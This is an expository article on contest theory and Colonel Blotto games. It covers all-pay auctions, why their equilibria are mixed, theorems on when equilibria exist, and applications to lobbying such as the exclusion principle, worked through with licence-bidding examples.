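# Contest theory and Colonel Blotto games: equilibria in conflicts decided by the larger investment

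## Conflicts decided by investment: the models and their terms

Contest theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies competitions in which rivals spend something scarce, such as money, effort or troops, and the spending decides who wins a prize. Examples include lobbying campaigns, patent races, elections and battles. In some models there is a single prize, and each rival chooses how much to invest. In others, rivals divide a fixed stock of resources among several prizes at once. The standard model of this second kind is the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921. In both kinds, theorists study how much rational rivals would invest and where, how often each would win, and how much of the prize's value they would use up in competing.

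### One licence, then five

Suppose a government will grant a broadcasting licence to one of two firms, A and B. The licence is worth 10 million euros to either of them. Each firm hires lobbyists and commissions studies without knowing what the other is spending, and the government gives the licence to whichever firm spends more. If A spends 4 million and B spends 3 million, A gains 6 million and B loses 3 million, because neither firm gets its spending back.

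Economists call a competition of this kind a contest, and the firms are its players. A player's stake is the value it puts on winning, and its investment is what it spends. Here both stakes are 10 million, though in general they can differ. The contest success function is the rule that turns the players' investments into each one's chance of winning. The ministry in the example follows the larger-wins rule, under which the larger investment wins for certain, even if it is larger by a single euro. Ties need a separate convention, such as a coin toss. An all-pay auction is a single contest under the larger-wins rule in which every player pays its investment, win or lose. If p is a player's chance of winning, V its stake and x its investment, its expected payoff is p·V − x.

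Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, give one reason why even a well-meaning politician might award a prize to the biggest spender. The politician wants the prize to go to the lobbyist who values it most but cannot observe those values. Lobbyists with more to gain spend more on average, so the politician can treat spending as a signal. The rule suits some political prizes better than others. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, had in mind prizes that one party takes whole, such as a monopoly right or the site of a government facility. They distinguish these from politics by compromise, where a government trades off the interests of gainers and losers and each side gets part of what it wants.

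The main alternative is the lottery rule, under which a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If A invests 4 million and its opponent 3 million, A wins with probability 4/7. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) explain in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* that the choice between the rules depends on how much noise the modeller thinks affects the outcome. The larger-wins rule fits where luck plays little part, or where the modeller believes the model already includes every factor that matters. The lottery rule allows for luck and omitted factors. It also softens competition, because a slightly larger investment no longer guarantees the prize.

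Suppose the ministry now grants five regional licences of equal value on the same day. Each firm has 20 lobbyists on the payroll until the end of the year, so it no longer decides how much to spend, only where to send them. Firm A sends four lobbyists to each region. Firm B sends seven, seven and six to three regions and nobody to the other two. B wins three of the five licences with the same number of lobbyists as A. This is a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players simultaneously divide their budgets over several contests and the larger allocation wins each one. The separate contests are called battlefields.

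### Two ways to pay

Besides the number of licences, the two examples differ in whether unused resources keep their value. In the first, a firm keeps every euro it doesn't spend. In the second, the firm has already committed the lobbyists' salaries, so it saves nothing by leaving a lobbyist at the office. The team is a use-it-or-lose-it budget, a fixed stock of resources with no value outside the contest. Troops on the day of a battle and a campaign fund in the last week before an election come close to this.

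Kovenock and Roberson write both linear costs and use-it-or-lose-it budgets as cost functions. With linear costs, each unit of investment costs a constant amount c, and a player can buy any number of units. With a use-it-or-lose-it budget, units cost nothing up to the limit B, and the cost beyond B is infinite, so a player cannot exceed it. Nearly all results in the subject depend on which of these a modeller picks.

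Players with use-it-or-lose-it budgets have no shared interest. They compete for the same five licences, so whatever A fails to win, B wins. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game because the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Rivals who pay out of their own pockets do have a shared interest, because they keep what they don't spend. If the two firms spend 4 and 3 million on the 10 million licence, they have 3 million left between them. If they spend 1 million and nothing, they have 9 million. Both would do better, on average, if they agreed to spend less, although each would then be tempted to spend a little more than agreed.

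The models also differ in whether their contests are linked. Suppose firms compete for five licences whose values add up, and each firm pays for what it spends but faces no spending limit. A firm's payoff is then a sum of five terms of the form p·V − x (the probability of winning times the licence's value, minus spending), and changing its spending on the third licence alters only the third term. Kovenock and Roberson state as a lemma that the players can treat such a conflict as five separate contests, so solving one solves them all. A budget links the contests because a lobbyist sent to one region is unavailable to the others. A prize that depends on the combination of wins also links them. For example, a presidential candidate needs enough states for a majority in the Electoral College and gains nothing from winning more.

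Real players often have both a spending cap and other uses for whatever they do not spend, which puts them between the two cases. Kovenock and Roberson model this with a cost of c per unit up to the budget and an infinite cost beyond it. According to *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024), when the two budgets are not too unequal, the solutions of this mixed game correspond one to one with those of the ordinary Colonel Blotto game, so results for the simpler model carry over. In *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, Young (1978) has two lobbyists with equal budgets bidding for the votes of a legislature, and leaves the bribes out of the payoffs because winning is worth incomparably more. This simplification is reasonable for a high-stakes bill but not for a minor permit.

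### Strategies, equilibrium and value

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as "spend 4 million" or "send four lobbyists to each region". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices, from which the player draws one at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Matching pennies shows why a player would want to randomise. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. No pair of pure strategies can be an equilibrium, since in each of the four possible outcomes the loser would have won by turning their own coin over. Against a fair toss, however, either player breaks even on average whatever they do. If both toss fairly, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so two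 fair tosses are a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. A player who used any other odds could be exploited. For example, if Odd showed heads 60 per cent of the time, Even could win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always showing heads.

Suppose a match on heads pays Even three pennies and the other payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium both players show heads only one time in three, even though heads can now win Even more. When Even does so, a round in which Odd shows heads brings Even an average of 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a penny, and a round in which Odd shows tails brings −1 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, again 1/3. Odd therefore cannot gain by favoring either side, and Odd's probabilities leave Even indifferent in the same way. Each player's probabilities depend on the rival's payoffs. The same is true of mixed strategies in contests, where the choices are amounts of money or ways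 of dividing an army.

That third of a penny is the value of the game, which is both the average payoff Even can secure however well Odd plays and the most Odd need concede on average however well Even plays. It is not obvious that these two amounts should always be equal. Jean Ville, who worked with Borel in the 1930s, recalled the puzzle in an essay translated into English in *Game theory, duality, economic growth* (Ville 2009). Borel pictured each player choosing from a library of instruction manuals, each of which settles in advance what to do in every situation. The manuals can beat one another in a circle, so there may be no best one, and a player does better to draw a manual at random with well-chosen probabilities. It remained open whether the amount one side could guarantee might still be less than the limit the other side could impose. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two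 are equal in any two-player constant-sum game with finitely many pure strategies.

Theorists like the constant-sum case because every equilibrium of such a game yields the same payoffs, so the question of how much a side with half the resources should expect to win has one answer. A game in which investments cost money can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Von Neumann's proof that constant-sum games have equilibria does not cover games with infinitely many possible allocations, which arise when resources are infinitely divisible. The Colonel Blotto game still has equilibria in this case, but Young showed that the vote-buying game does not always have one, for instance when exactly one legislator can block a bill but cannot pass it alone.

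### From Borel to the all-pay auction

Borel's 1921 note described the game now called Colonel Blotto. It also introduced the notions of strategy and mixed strategy, so some authors date modern game theory from it, according to *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022). Young describes Borel's example as a problem of defence, in which an aggressor and a defender with equal forces contest three points. Accounts differ on when Borel solved it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) credits the 1921 note with equilibrium strategies for equal budgets and three battlefields of equal value. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2020) dates that solution to Borel's 1938 book with Ville. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* gives the same date, which is probably right.

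Colonel Blotto entered the research literature after the war, in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a June 1950 memorandum for the RAND Corporation's work with the US Air Force. In this game, Blotto and an enemy divide their forces among a number of hills of different value. Blotto gains a hill's value if his force there is larger, loses the same amount if the enemy's is larger, and gets nothing for a tie. (Later authors mostly count only the hills a player wins, which shifts and rescales the payoffs without changing anyone's best strategy.) Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with any forces, for three hills with equal forces, and for any larger number of equally valuable hills with equal forces. The case of unequal forces on three or more hills remained unsolved until the economist Brian Roberson's 2006 paper.

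The name "Colonel Blotto" is older than the work of the two RAND authors, though histories of the subject often credit them with it too. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced it through a 1949 article by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote as if readers already knew the colonel, to a puzzle book that Hubert Phillips published in 1933. Phillips's Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, which hold three enemy units in an unknown arrangement, and he scores points for fortresses and for enemy units overcome.

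Single-prize contests entered economics separately, through the study of monopolies and tariffs. In 1967 Gordon Tullock pointed out that these can cost society more than the usual textbook loss, because people use up resources fighting to get them. Economists call the income from such a privilege a rent and the fight for it rent seeking. In 1980 Tullock modeled this fight as a contest in which a player's chance of winning rises with its investment. The lottery rule is the simplest case of his formula. The all-pay auction followed at the end of the decade. Hillman and Samet worked out its equilibrium for equal stakes, in which the rivals' total spending equals the value of the prize on average. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, then let the stakes differ. Contenders with low stakes tend to stay out, which may be why many political prizes attract few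 contenders, who spend little relative to what the prizes are worth.

Economists have since used the all-pay auction to model lobbying, patent races, promotion tournaments and arms races, as Amann and Leininger (1996) record. They have used Tullock's model mainly for rent seeking and campaign spending, where the bigger spender often loses. The Colonel Blotto game has been applied to problems with many fronts: candidates dividing money among states, firms dividing advertising among regions, and defenders of computer networks deciding which machines to protect. Paarporn and Marden add coast guards placing vessels against smugglers and wildlife agencies placing rangers against poachers, and they suggest that practitioners who can fit their problem to the model could get solutions with guaranteed performance. The guarantee is proved only within the model, so it helps a park ranger only if the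 poachers' resources are roughly what the ranger thinks they are and the larger force does win.

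## Why equilibria in these contests are usually mixed

### The cycle that rules out fixed choices

Suppose the two firms that each value a broadcasting licence at 10 million euros both settle on a definite amount to spend. If A spends 4 million, B's best reply is to spend slightly more, perhaps 4.01 million, which wins the licence and leaves a gain of 5.99 million. A would then want to spend 4.02 million, B 4.03 million, and so on. Once one firm is spending 9.99 million, the other can gain nothing by outbidding it and does better to spend nothing. The leading firm would then rather spend 0.01 million, which is enough to beat zero. Its rival would reply with 0.02 million, and spending would rise again.

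Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth 10 million, the one that spends more wins it, and neither gets its money back. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If the amounts differ and the loser is spending anything, it would do better to spend nothing. If the loser is already spending nothing, the winner could spend half as much and still win. If both spend the same amount below 10 million, either could add a cent and win for certain instead of half the time. If both spend the same amount and it is 10 million or more, each loses at least 5 million on average and would do better to stay out.

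With fixed budgets the cycle is different because a firm saves nothing by giving up. Suppose each firm has nine lobbyists to send to three regions with equally valuable licences. Firm A starts by sending three to each region, and the firms then take turns replying to each other's latest allocation.

| Turn | Firm | Lobbyists in regions 1, 2, 3 | Regions won against the rival's last allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
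| 1 | A | 3, 3, 3 | |
| 2 | B | 4, 4, 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | A | 5, 2, 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | B | 1, 4, 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A | 2, 5, 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | B | 4, 1, 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 7 | A | 5, 2, 2 | 1 and 2 |

At turn 7 A is back where it was at turn 3, and the firms can repeat this cycle forever. A firm always has a reply that wins two of the three licences. The rival has at least three of its nine lobbyists in its strongest region, so the firm can concede that region and send one more lobbyist than the rival to each of the other two, which takes at most eight. In a pure equilibrium each firm would therefore have to win at least two licences. There are only three, so no pure equilibrium exists.

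The argument depends on five features of the model:

- The firms move simultaneously. If B saw A's spending first, B would simply pick its best reply and A would plan for that, with no need for either to randomise.
- Any margin wins. If luck matters enough, the firms can settle on fixed amounts.
- Investment is costly or limited. If lobbying were free and unlimited, neither firm would ever drop back and the spending would rise without end.
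- Each firm knows the other's stake and budget. A firm that alone knows its own stake can spend a fixed amount that depends on it, and the rival's ignorance does the work of a random draw.
- Neither firm can outbid the other everywhere, and nothing stops a firm from outbidding slightly. With nine lobbyists against two, A sends three to each region and wins all of them. A low enough spending cap also ends the cycle, since both firms then spend exactly the cap and leave the rest to the coin toss.

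When budgets are equal, the firms need to randomise only if there are at least three regions. With two equally valuable regions, a firm that outbids its rival in one is outbid in the other, so each firm always gets the value of one licence and any split of the full budget is equally good.

### Ties and the existence of an equilibrium

Ruling out pure equilibria does not show that a mixed one exists. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. His theorem, like von Neumann's, covers the game with nine lobbyists but not a contest in which a firm can spend any amount. Later theorems cover infinite games whose payoffs vary continuously with the players' choices, but payoffs in a contest jump at ties. If a rival spends 4 million, a firm loses 3.99 million by spending 3.99 million, gains 1 million on average by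 spending 4 million, and gains 5.99 million by spending 4.01 million.

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957 that such jumps can leave a game without an equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Their game, which Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) discuss in *All Games Have Equilibria*, is a Colonel Blotto game with a head start. Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 has another half unit that cannot leave the second battlefield. Player 1 can therefore win at most one of the two. Player 1 scores +1 for winning a battlefield, 0 for tying one and losing the other, and −1 for losing both. According to Wikipedia's article *Game without a value*, the highest average score that player 1 can guarantee is 1/3, while the lowest average to which player 2 can limit player 1 is 3/7. These two numbers would be equal in a finite constant-sum game. Because they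 differ here, the game has no equilibrium, and not even an approximate one once the allowed gain from deviating is small enough.

Both players may want to send just under half a unit to the first battlefield, but there is no largest number below a half. Whichever player is further from a half would therefore like to move closer, and at exactly a half the payoffs are different. Rounding the forces to a grid gives each player a largest amount below a half, and an equilibrium with it, but player 1's average payoff then depends on the grid. Khan and colleagues calculate that player 1 averages 0.4 if both players use the same grid. If player 2's grid comes closer to a half, player 1 averages only 1/3. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, found that the average can even settle outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7 as the grid gets finer.

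If the tie-breaking rule instead gives every tie to the same player, the payoffs still jump, but always in that player's favour, and the game has a value. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson prove this in *Competition for a Majority* for a wide class of constant-sum games whose jumps come from ties.

Three results from the economics literature say when a game with jumps has an equilibrium. The earliest is by Dasgupta and Maskin (1982), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1*, which reached a journal in 1986. They solve the game on finer and finer grids and ask when the limit of the solutions is itself an equilibrium. As Khan and colleagues summarise it, the theorem has three conditions, and the contest for one licence meets them all:

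- The jumps occur only on a thin set of outcomes. In the licence contest this is the line on which the two firms spend equal amounts.
- The sum of the players' payoffs never drops suddenly in the limit. Here the payoffs always add up to 10 million minus total spending, tie or no tie.
- The best payoff a player can reach does not drop suddenly when its rivals change their choices slightly. A firm facing a rival who spends y million can get as close as it likes to 10 − y by outbidding, or zero by staying out, and both change smoothly with y.

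Philip Reny's 1999 theorem replaces these with a single condition, better-reply security. Suppose a sequence of strategy combinations approaches one that is not an equilibrium, and the payoffs along the sequence converge. Some player must then have a strategy that secures strictly more than that player's limiting payoff, even if the rivals shift their strategies slightly. For example, if both firms spend close to 4 million, with A slightly ahead, B's payoff is close to −4 million. B can spend 4.1 million and secure 5.9 million as long as A stays near 4 million, so the condition holds at this point. *Equilibrium existence in games with ties* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2023) uses Reny's condition to prove that equilibria exist in a general form of all-pay contest.

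Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, assume almost nothing about the payoffs, but they let the tie-breaking rule be part of the solution. They prove that there is always some rule for dividing the prize at ties under which the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Choosing the rule this way is reasonable where the model doesn't specify what happens at ties. Khan and colleagues object that in an auction the tie-breaking rule is part of the game, so changing it means analysing a different game.

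Their own solution keeps the rule but widens the definition of a mixed strategy. A player may put all its probability "just under a half" without putting it on any particular number. With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, including Sion and Wolfe's. The drawback is that a constant-sum game can have more than one value, as the results of 0.4 and 1/3 show. Most contests don't need this extension, but it identifies exactly what the ordinary theory loses when it moves from a grid to the continuum.

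### Do the theorems cover Colonel Blotto?

Papers on Colonel Blotto have often cited a general theorem to show that an equilibrium exists. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* cites Reny's theorem, and *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* cites Dasgupta and Maskin's. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, point out that the conditions of both theorems can fail when budgets are fixed and ties split a battlefield's value equally.

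Their example has two battlefields, each worth half the total, with budgets of 1 for A and 1/3 for B. If A sends 1/3 to the first battlefield and 2/3 to the second, while B sends its whole budget to the first, they tie there and A wins the second. A gets 3/4 of the total value and B gets 1/4. If A then moves a tiny amount from the second battlefield to the first, both of its allocations exceed B's whole budget, and B gets nothing whatever it does. Better-reply security requires that one of the players be able to secure more than its limiting payoff as the amount moved shrinks to zero. A cannot, because its limiting payoff is already the total value, and B cannot secure anything. B has no budget left to add, unlike a narrowly outbid firm in the licence contest, which could always bid a little more.

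An equilibrium still exists in this example, since A can put 1/2 on each battlefield and win both, but the shortcut fails. Bichler and Ghosh therefore prove directly that, with unequal budgets, the most A can guarantee itself equals the lowest ceiling B can impose. They first shift A's allocations slightly at random, within its budget, so that A never sends any exact amount to a battlefield with positive probability. This barely lowers A's payoff. Where the two sides tied at a positive amount, A now wins about half the time, which is worth the same as a tie, and where both sent nothing, A now wins outright. Ties against the randomized strategy have probability zero, so A's payoff varies continuously with B's allocation. An older minimax theorem, which places no continuity requirement on A's side, then gives the equality. So for any margin, however small, there are strategies from which neither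 player can gain more than that margin by deviating.

If forces are rounded to a fine grid, an equilibrium of the rounded game need not be an approximate equilibrium of the original game. With two equal battlefields and budgets of 1 and 2/3, Bichler and Ghosh construct an exact equilibrium of the rounded game from which the weaker player can gain 1/12 of the total value by choosing amounts between the grid points, however fine the grid.

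The tie-breaking rule usually doesn't change how much each player wins. Barelli and colleagues prove that every way of settling ties gives the same value if the game has a property they call payoff approachability, which means roughly that a player can always avoid ties by a small shift while giving up almost nothing. For two players competing for a single prize, *Contests with Ties* (Chen and Sela, 2007) shows that equilibrium efforts do not depend on the prize for a tie as long as it is smaller than the prize for winning. The rule can matter, however, when budgets are at a threshold. Suppose one side has three units and the other has one, on three equal battlefields. If the stronger side wins ties, it puts one unit on each and takes all three. If ties split the value, the weaker side can put its unit on a battlefield chosen at random and expect to win at least a third of a battlefield,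 because the stronger side can put more than one unit on at most two of them. Researchers studying unequal budgets sometimes adjust the tie-breaking rule for this reason, and *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) cites Roberson's remark that an equilibrium may not exist without such an adjustment.

### What a mixed strategy means

In the equilibrium of the contest for one licence, each firm draws its spending at random between 0 and 10 million, with every amount equally likely. Spending x million then wins with probability x/10 and brings an expected payoff of 10 · x/10 − x = 0. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that this is the only equilibrium when two firms have equal stakes. It is hard to believe that most boards of directors literally choose their lobbying budgets at random.

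Another problem is that firms have no reason to make all amounts equally likely. If a firm expects its rival to do so, it gets zero on average from spending 2 million, 7 million or any mixture of the two. But the equilibrium requires each firm to randomize this way, because if A always spent 2 million, B would spend 2.01 million and gain 7.99 million. Game theorists have proposed three answers to this problem, each based on a different account of what the probabilities describe.

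Borel and von Neumann thought of deliberate randomisation, which keeps a player from being predictable. The case for it is strong when the game is constant-sum. In the game with nine lobbyists, a firm whose allocation leaks out can expect only one of the three licences. A firm that draws its allocation with the equilibrium probabilities wins at least one and a half on average, even against a rival who knows those probabilities. Drawing with these probabilities does as well as any other choice if the rival is also playing its equilibrium strategy, and it protects the firm if the rival has spotted a pattern. Randomising gives no such protection in the contest for one licence. There, a firm that draws its spending at random loses 5 million on average against a rival who always spends 10 million, while a firm that stays out loses nothing.

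On another view, nobody randomises. Each firm chooses a definite amount, and the probabilities describe what its rival believes it will choose. John Harsanyi gave this view its best-known support in 1973, when he showed that if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player can see, then in almost all finite games the mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which each player has one best choice. Something similar happens in the licence contest. Suppose each firm's stake is between 10 and 10.1 million, with all values equally likely, and only the firm knows its own stake. In equilibrium a firm with a stake of 10.02 million spends about 2 million, and one with a stake of 10.08 million spends about 8 million. To the rival, the spending looks like a random draw between 0 and roughly 10 million. Baye and colleagues note that the all-pay auction is the limit of many such models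 as the uncertainty vanishes.

This removes the need for a wheel, but it gives each firm only a weak reason to spend the predicted amount. A difference of 60,000 euros in the stake changes spending by 6 million, and a firm that ignored its private information and spent some other amount in the range would lose very little. The view also assumes a lot about what the players know. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that the beliefs of two players form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. Two firms that conceal their lobbying plans would find the last condition hard to meet.

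Nash suggested a third reading in his 1950 dissertation. Players from a large population play the same game repeatedly, each with a fixed habit, and the probabilities are the frequencies of those habits. No one has to be indifferent on purpose, because a habit that becomes too common loses money and people drop it. This reading fits an industry in which hundreds of firms bid for similar contracts better than it fits a single battle. It also requires the frequencies to settle down, and the cycle of replies in the table gives some reason to doubt that they will. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that they do settle in finite two-player constant-sum games, such as the one with nine lobbyists, if each side keeps choosing a best reply to the other's average past behaviour rather than to its latest move. Outside constant-sum games the same process can cycle for ever, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964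 with an example in which each player has three strategies.

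## The all-pay auction when the stakes are known

### Two firms with stakes of 10 and 6 million

Suppose that the broadcasting licence is still worth 10 million euros to firm A but only 6 million to firm B, and that both firms know this. As with equal stakes, the equilibrium is mixed, so each firm must be indifferent among all the amounts it might spend. This condition and a few facts about which amounts the firms use determine the equilibrium.

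Neither firm can have a mass point at a positive amount. Suppose B spent exactly 3 million with some positive probability. A would then never spend slightly less than 3 million, because spending slightly more would raise its chance of winning by a jump for almost no extra money. B could then spend a little less than 3 million and win as often as before. If both firms had a mass point at 3 million, each would gain by spending slightly more. For the same reason, the firms cannot both have a mass point at zero, but one of them can, because it cannot spend less. The firms' spending also cannot have gaps. If neither ever spent between 2 and 3 million, a firm spending slightly over 3 million could drop to 2 million and win almost as often. So both firms spread their spending over one unbroken range that starts at zero.

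B never spends more than 6 million, since it would then lose money even by winning. A can therefore win for certain by spending slightly more than 6 million, which guarantees it almost 4 million. A's smallest amounts must earn at least that much on average, and an amount near zero can do so only if B spends nothing with positive probability. A, by the argument about mass points, then does not. B's smallest amounts therefore almost never win, so B's average payoff is zero. The top of the range must be 6 million, because if it were 5 million, B could spend slightly more than that and gain nearly 1 million. A wins for certain by spending 6 million and earns 4 million, so every amount in the range must earn A 4 million on average.

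Now let F_A(x) be the probability that A spends at most x million, and F_B(x) the same for B. If B spends x, it wins whenever A spends less, so B's indifference requires 6 · F_A(x) − x = 0. A's requires 10 · F_B(x) − x = 4. Solving each equation gives:

- F_A(x) = x/6, so A spends any amount between 0 and 6 million with equal likelihood.
- F_B(x) = (4 + x)/10, so B spends nothing with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same range, again evenly.

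A spends 3 million on average and B spends 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 million. B wins half the time when it spends something and never otherwise, so its chance of winning is 0.3 and A's is 0.7. The expected payoffs are therefore 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 million for A and 0.3 × 6 − 1.8 = 0 for B. For any stakes v1 ≥ v2, player 1 draws its spending evenly from 0 to v2. Player 2 spends nothing with probability (v1 − v2)/v1 and otherwise draws from the same range. Their expected payoffs are v1 − v2 and 0. Total spending averages v2(v1 + v2)/(2·v1), or 4.8 million here, although people in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts.

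As in matching pennies, each side's probabilities depend on its rival's payoffs, here the rival's stake. An extra million costs A a million whether it wins or loses, so with 10 million at stake, A is indifferent to spending it only if it raises A's chance of winning by exactly 1/10. That increase is the probability that B's spending falls within the extra million. The table keeps B's stake at 6 million and varies A's.

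| A's stake (millions) | A's average spending | Chance that B spends nothing | B's average spending | Total | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.85 |

If the firm that values the licence more comes to value it twice as much, it spends no more on average. It wins more often only because its rival gives up more often. Uneven stakes therefore reduce total spending, so a politician who wants as much money as possible from two lobbyists would prefer them to be evenly matched.

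Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in ability has the same effect as a difference in valuations. If both firms value the licence at 10 million euros, but B must pay 1.67 euros for influence that A can buy for one, B can buy only about 6 million units of influence for 10 million euros. The two firms then behave as if their stakes were 10 million and 6 million.

### Three or more firms

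If a third firm, C, joins with a stake of 5 million, it has to outspend both rivals to win. Spending x achieves this with probability x/6 · (4 + x)/10. C's expected payoff is negative for every positive x up to 6, so it stays out and the other two firms keep the same strategies. Baye and colleagues confirm that this equilibrium is the only one whenever the two highest stakes differ from each other and from all the rest. Adding weaker firms to a contest between two equally strong ones also changes nothing.

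Matters change when three or more players share the highest stake. Hillman and Samet had found an equilibrium in which all of them behave alike and others in which some stay out altogether, and they believed that the list was complete. Baye and colleagues showed that there is a continuum in between. With three firms and a stake of 10 million each, choose any number b between 0 and 10. The equilibrium then has two parts:

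- Above b, all three firms randomise in the same way, with F(x) = √(x/10). Each must beat two rivals, which happens with probability F(x)² = x/10, and so each breaks even.
- Below b, only A and B are active. C puts its remaining probability, √(b/10), on spending nothing. For A to break even it needs F_B(x) · √(b/10) = x/10, so F_B(x) = x/√(10b), and F_A is the same.

If b = 2.5, C stays out half the time and A and B each use F(x) = x/5 up to 2.5 million. C would lose money on average by spending, say, 1 million, because it would beat both rivals with probability 1/25, which is worth 0.4 million. At b = 0 all three firms behave alike, and at b = 10 C never takes part. Since b is arbitrary, the theory does not predict which of these equilibria the firms will play, or explain how they would settle on one without talking to each other.

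Total spending averages 10 million in every equilibrium, because one firm always receives a licence worth 10 million and each firm's average payoff is zero. At b = 0, each firm spends 3.33 million on average. At b = 2.5, A and B spend 3.54 million each and C spends 2.92 million. At b = 10, A and B spend 5 million each and C spends nothing.

The same bookkeeping explains why the total varies when one strong firm faces several equal weaker ones. Suppose the licence is worth 10 million to A and 6 million each to B and C. In every equilibrium A earns 4 million and the others earn nothing. If A wins with probability P, the licence is worth 10P + 6(1 − P) million to its winner on average, and total spending is that amount minus A's 4 million, or 2 + 4P. If C stays out, P is 0.7 and the total is 4.8 million. If B and C both take part and behave alike, P falls to 0.66 and the total to 4.64 million,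 because A spends only 2.6 million on average. A must be indifferent among the amounts it might spend, so the chance that all its rivals spend less than x million is (4 + x)/10, however many rivals there are. But B now has to beat C as well as A, and it would lose money by spending anything unless A tended to spend less than before.

Spending is highest when only one weaker firm is active and lowest when all the weaker firms behave alike. Baye and colleagues apply this to a regulator who must choose between a monopoly and competitive pricing. Several firms lobby for the monopoly profit, say 6 million. A consumer group lobbies against them and would gain that profit plus the 4 million that a monopoly would destroy. If all the lobbying is waste, society loses 6 million on average whichever equilibrium the parties play. If the lobbying money instead goes to the regulator, society loses only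 when a firm wins the monopoly, which costs 1.2 million on average with one firm lobbying and 1.36 million with two. Having fewer firms lobby is then better for both society and the regulator.

The gap between 4.8 and 4.64 million is small, and it depends on B and C having exactly the same stake. If C's stake were a cent lower, C would stay out and the continuum of equilibria would disappear. Exactly equal stakes are implausible for rival industries, but less so for identical challengers to an incumbent or for rivals who compete for a sum of money.

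### Barring the strongest lobbyist

A politician who keeps the money can gain by barring A. The contest is then between two firms that each value the licence at 6 million, and together they spend 6 million on average, up from 4.8 million. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, called this the exclusion principle. Shutting out the lobbyists who value the prize most may raise total contributions, because their presence discourages the others. The politician gains 1.2 million, but A loses 4 million, and the licence is certain to go to a firm that values it at only 6 million.

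Barring the strongest contender, A, raises total spending only if the remaining contenders are strong and evenly matched. If A, B and C have stakes of 10, 6 and 5 million, barring A would reduce total spending to 4.58 million. It would raise spending only if C's stake were above about 5.16 million. With stakes of 10, 9 and 6 million, A and B spend 8.55 million between them, while B and C would spend 5 million.

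*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) argues that the principle holds only if the politician must award the prize to the highest spender. Suppose the politician lets A and B compete but requires A to outspend B by almost 4 million to win. A then adds this margin to whatever it would have spent and B behaves as before, so A still wins seven times in ten. Total spending rises to nearly 8.8 million, far more than exclusion brings in. A still competes because the margin is slightly smaller than its 4 million advantage. A politician who can set such a margin never gains by barring the strongest contender.

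However, the politician can sometimes collect more by excluding the second-strongest bidder. With stakes of 10, 6 and 2 million, admitting only A and C and requiring A to outbid C by nearly 8 million yields almost 9.2 million. If A's only rival does not want the prize at all, the politician can get nearly the full 10 million, but the arrangement then looks like the ordinary bribe that lobbying was supposed to disguise.

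Gale and Stegeman conclude that officials probably shorten their lists of contestants for other reasons, such as the cost of evaluating many applications. Their criticism seems fair, but their own rule requires a politician who knows the two highest stakes and can openly handicap one of the lobbyists. A politician who can refuse a meeting but cannot announce a handicap is left with exclusion or a spending cap, either of which can raise total spending.

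### Finding payoffs without finding strategies

In the contest between A and B, we could find the payoffs of 4 million and zero before finding any of the probabilities. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008; published in *Econometrica* in 2009) shows that this is possible in a much broader class of contests. In its model, each player chooses a score, such as an amount of influence or the quality of a prototype, and the m players with the highest scores each win an identical prize. Costs can rise unevenly with the score and can differ between players in any way. A player may also have a head start, or may owe part of the cost only if it wins.

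Siegel defines a player's reach as the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. If there are m prizes and the players are ranked from highest reach to lowest, the threshold is the reach of player m + 1. A player's power is its payoff from winning with a score equal to the threshold. Except in certain borderline cases, each player's average payoff in every equilibrium is its power, or zero if its power is negative.

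Suppose that the government grants two identical licences, that no firm can hold both, and that the stakes of firms A, B, C and D are 10, 8, 6 and 3 million. If a firm's score is the money it spends, its reach equals its stake. The threshold is C's reach of 6 million, and the payoffs are 4 million for A, 2 million for B, and 0 for C and D.

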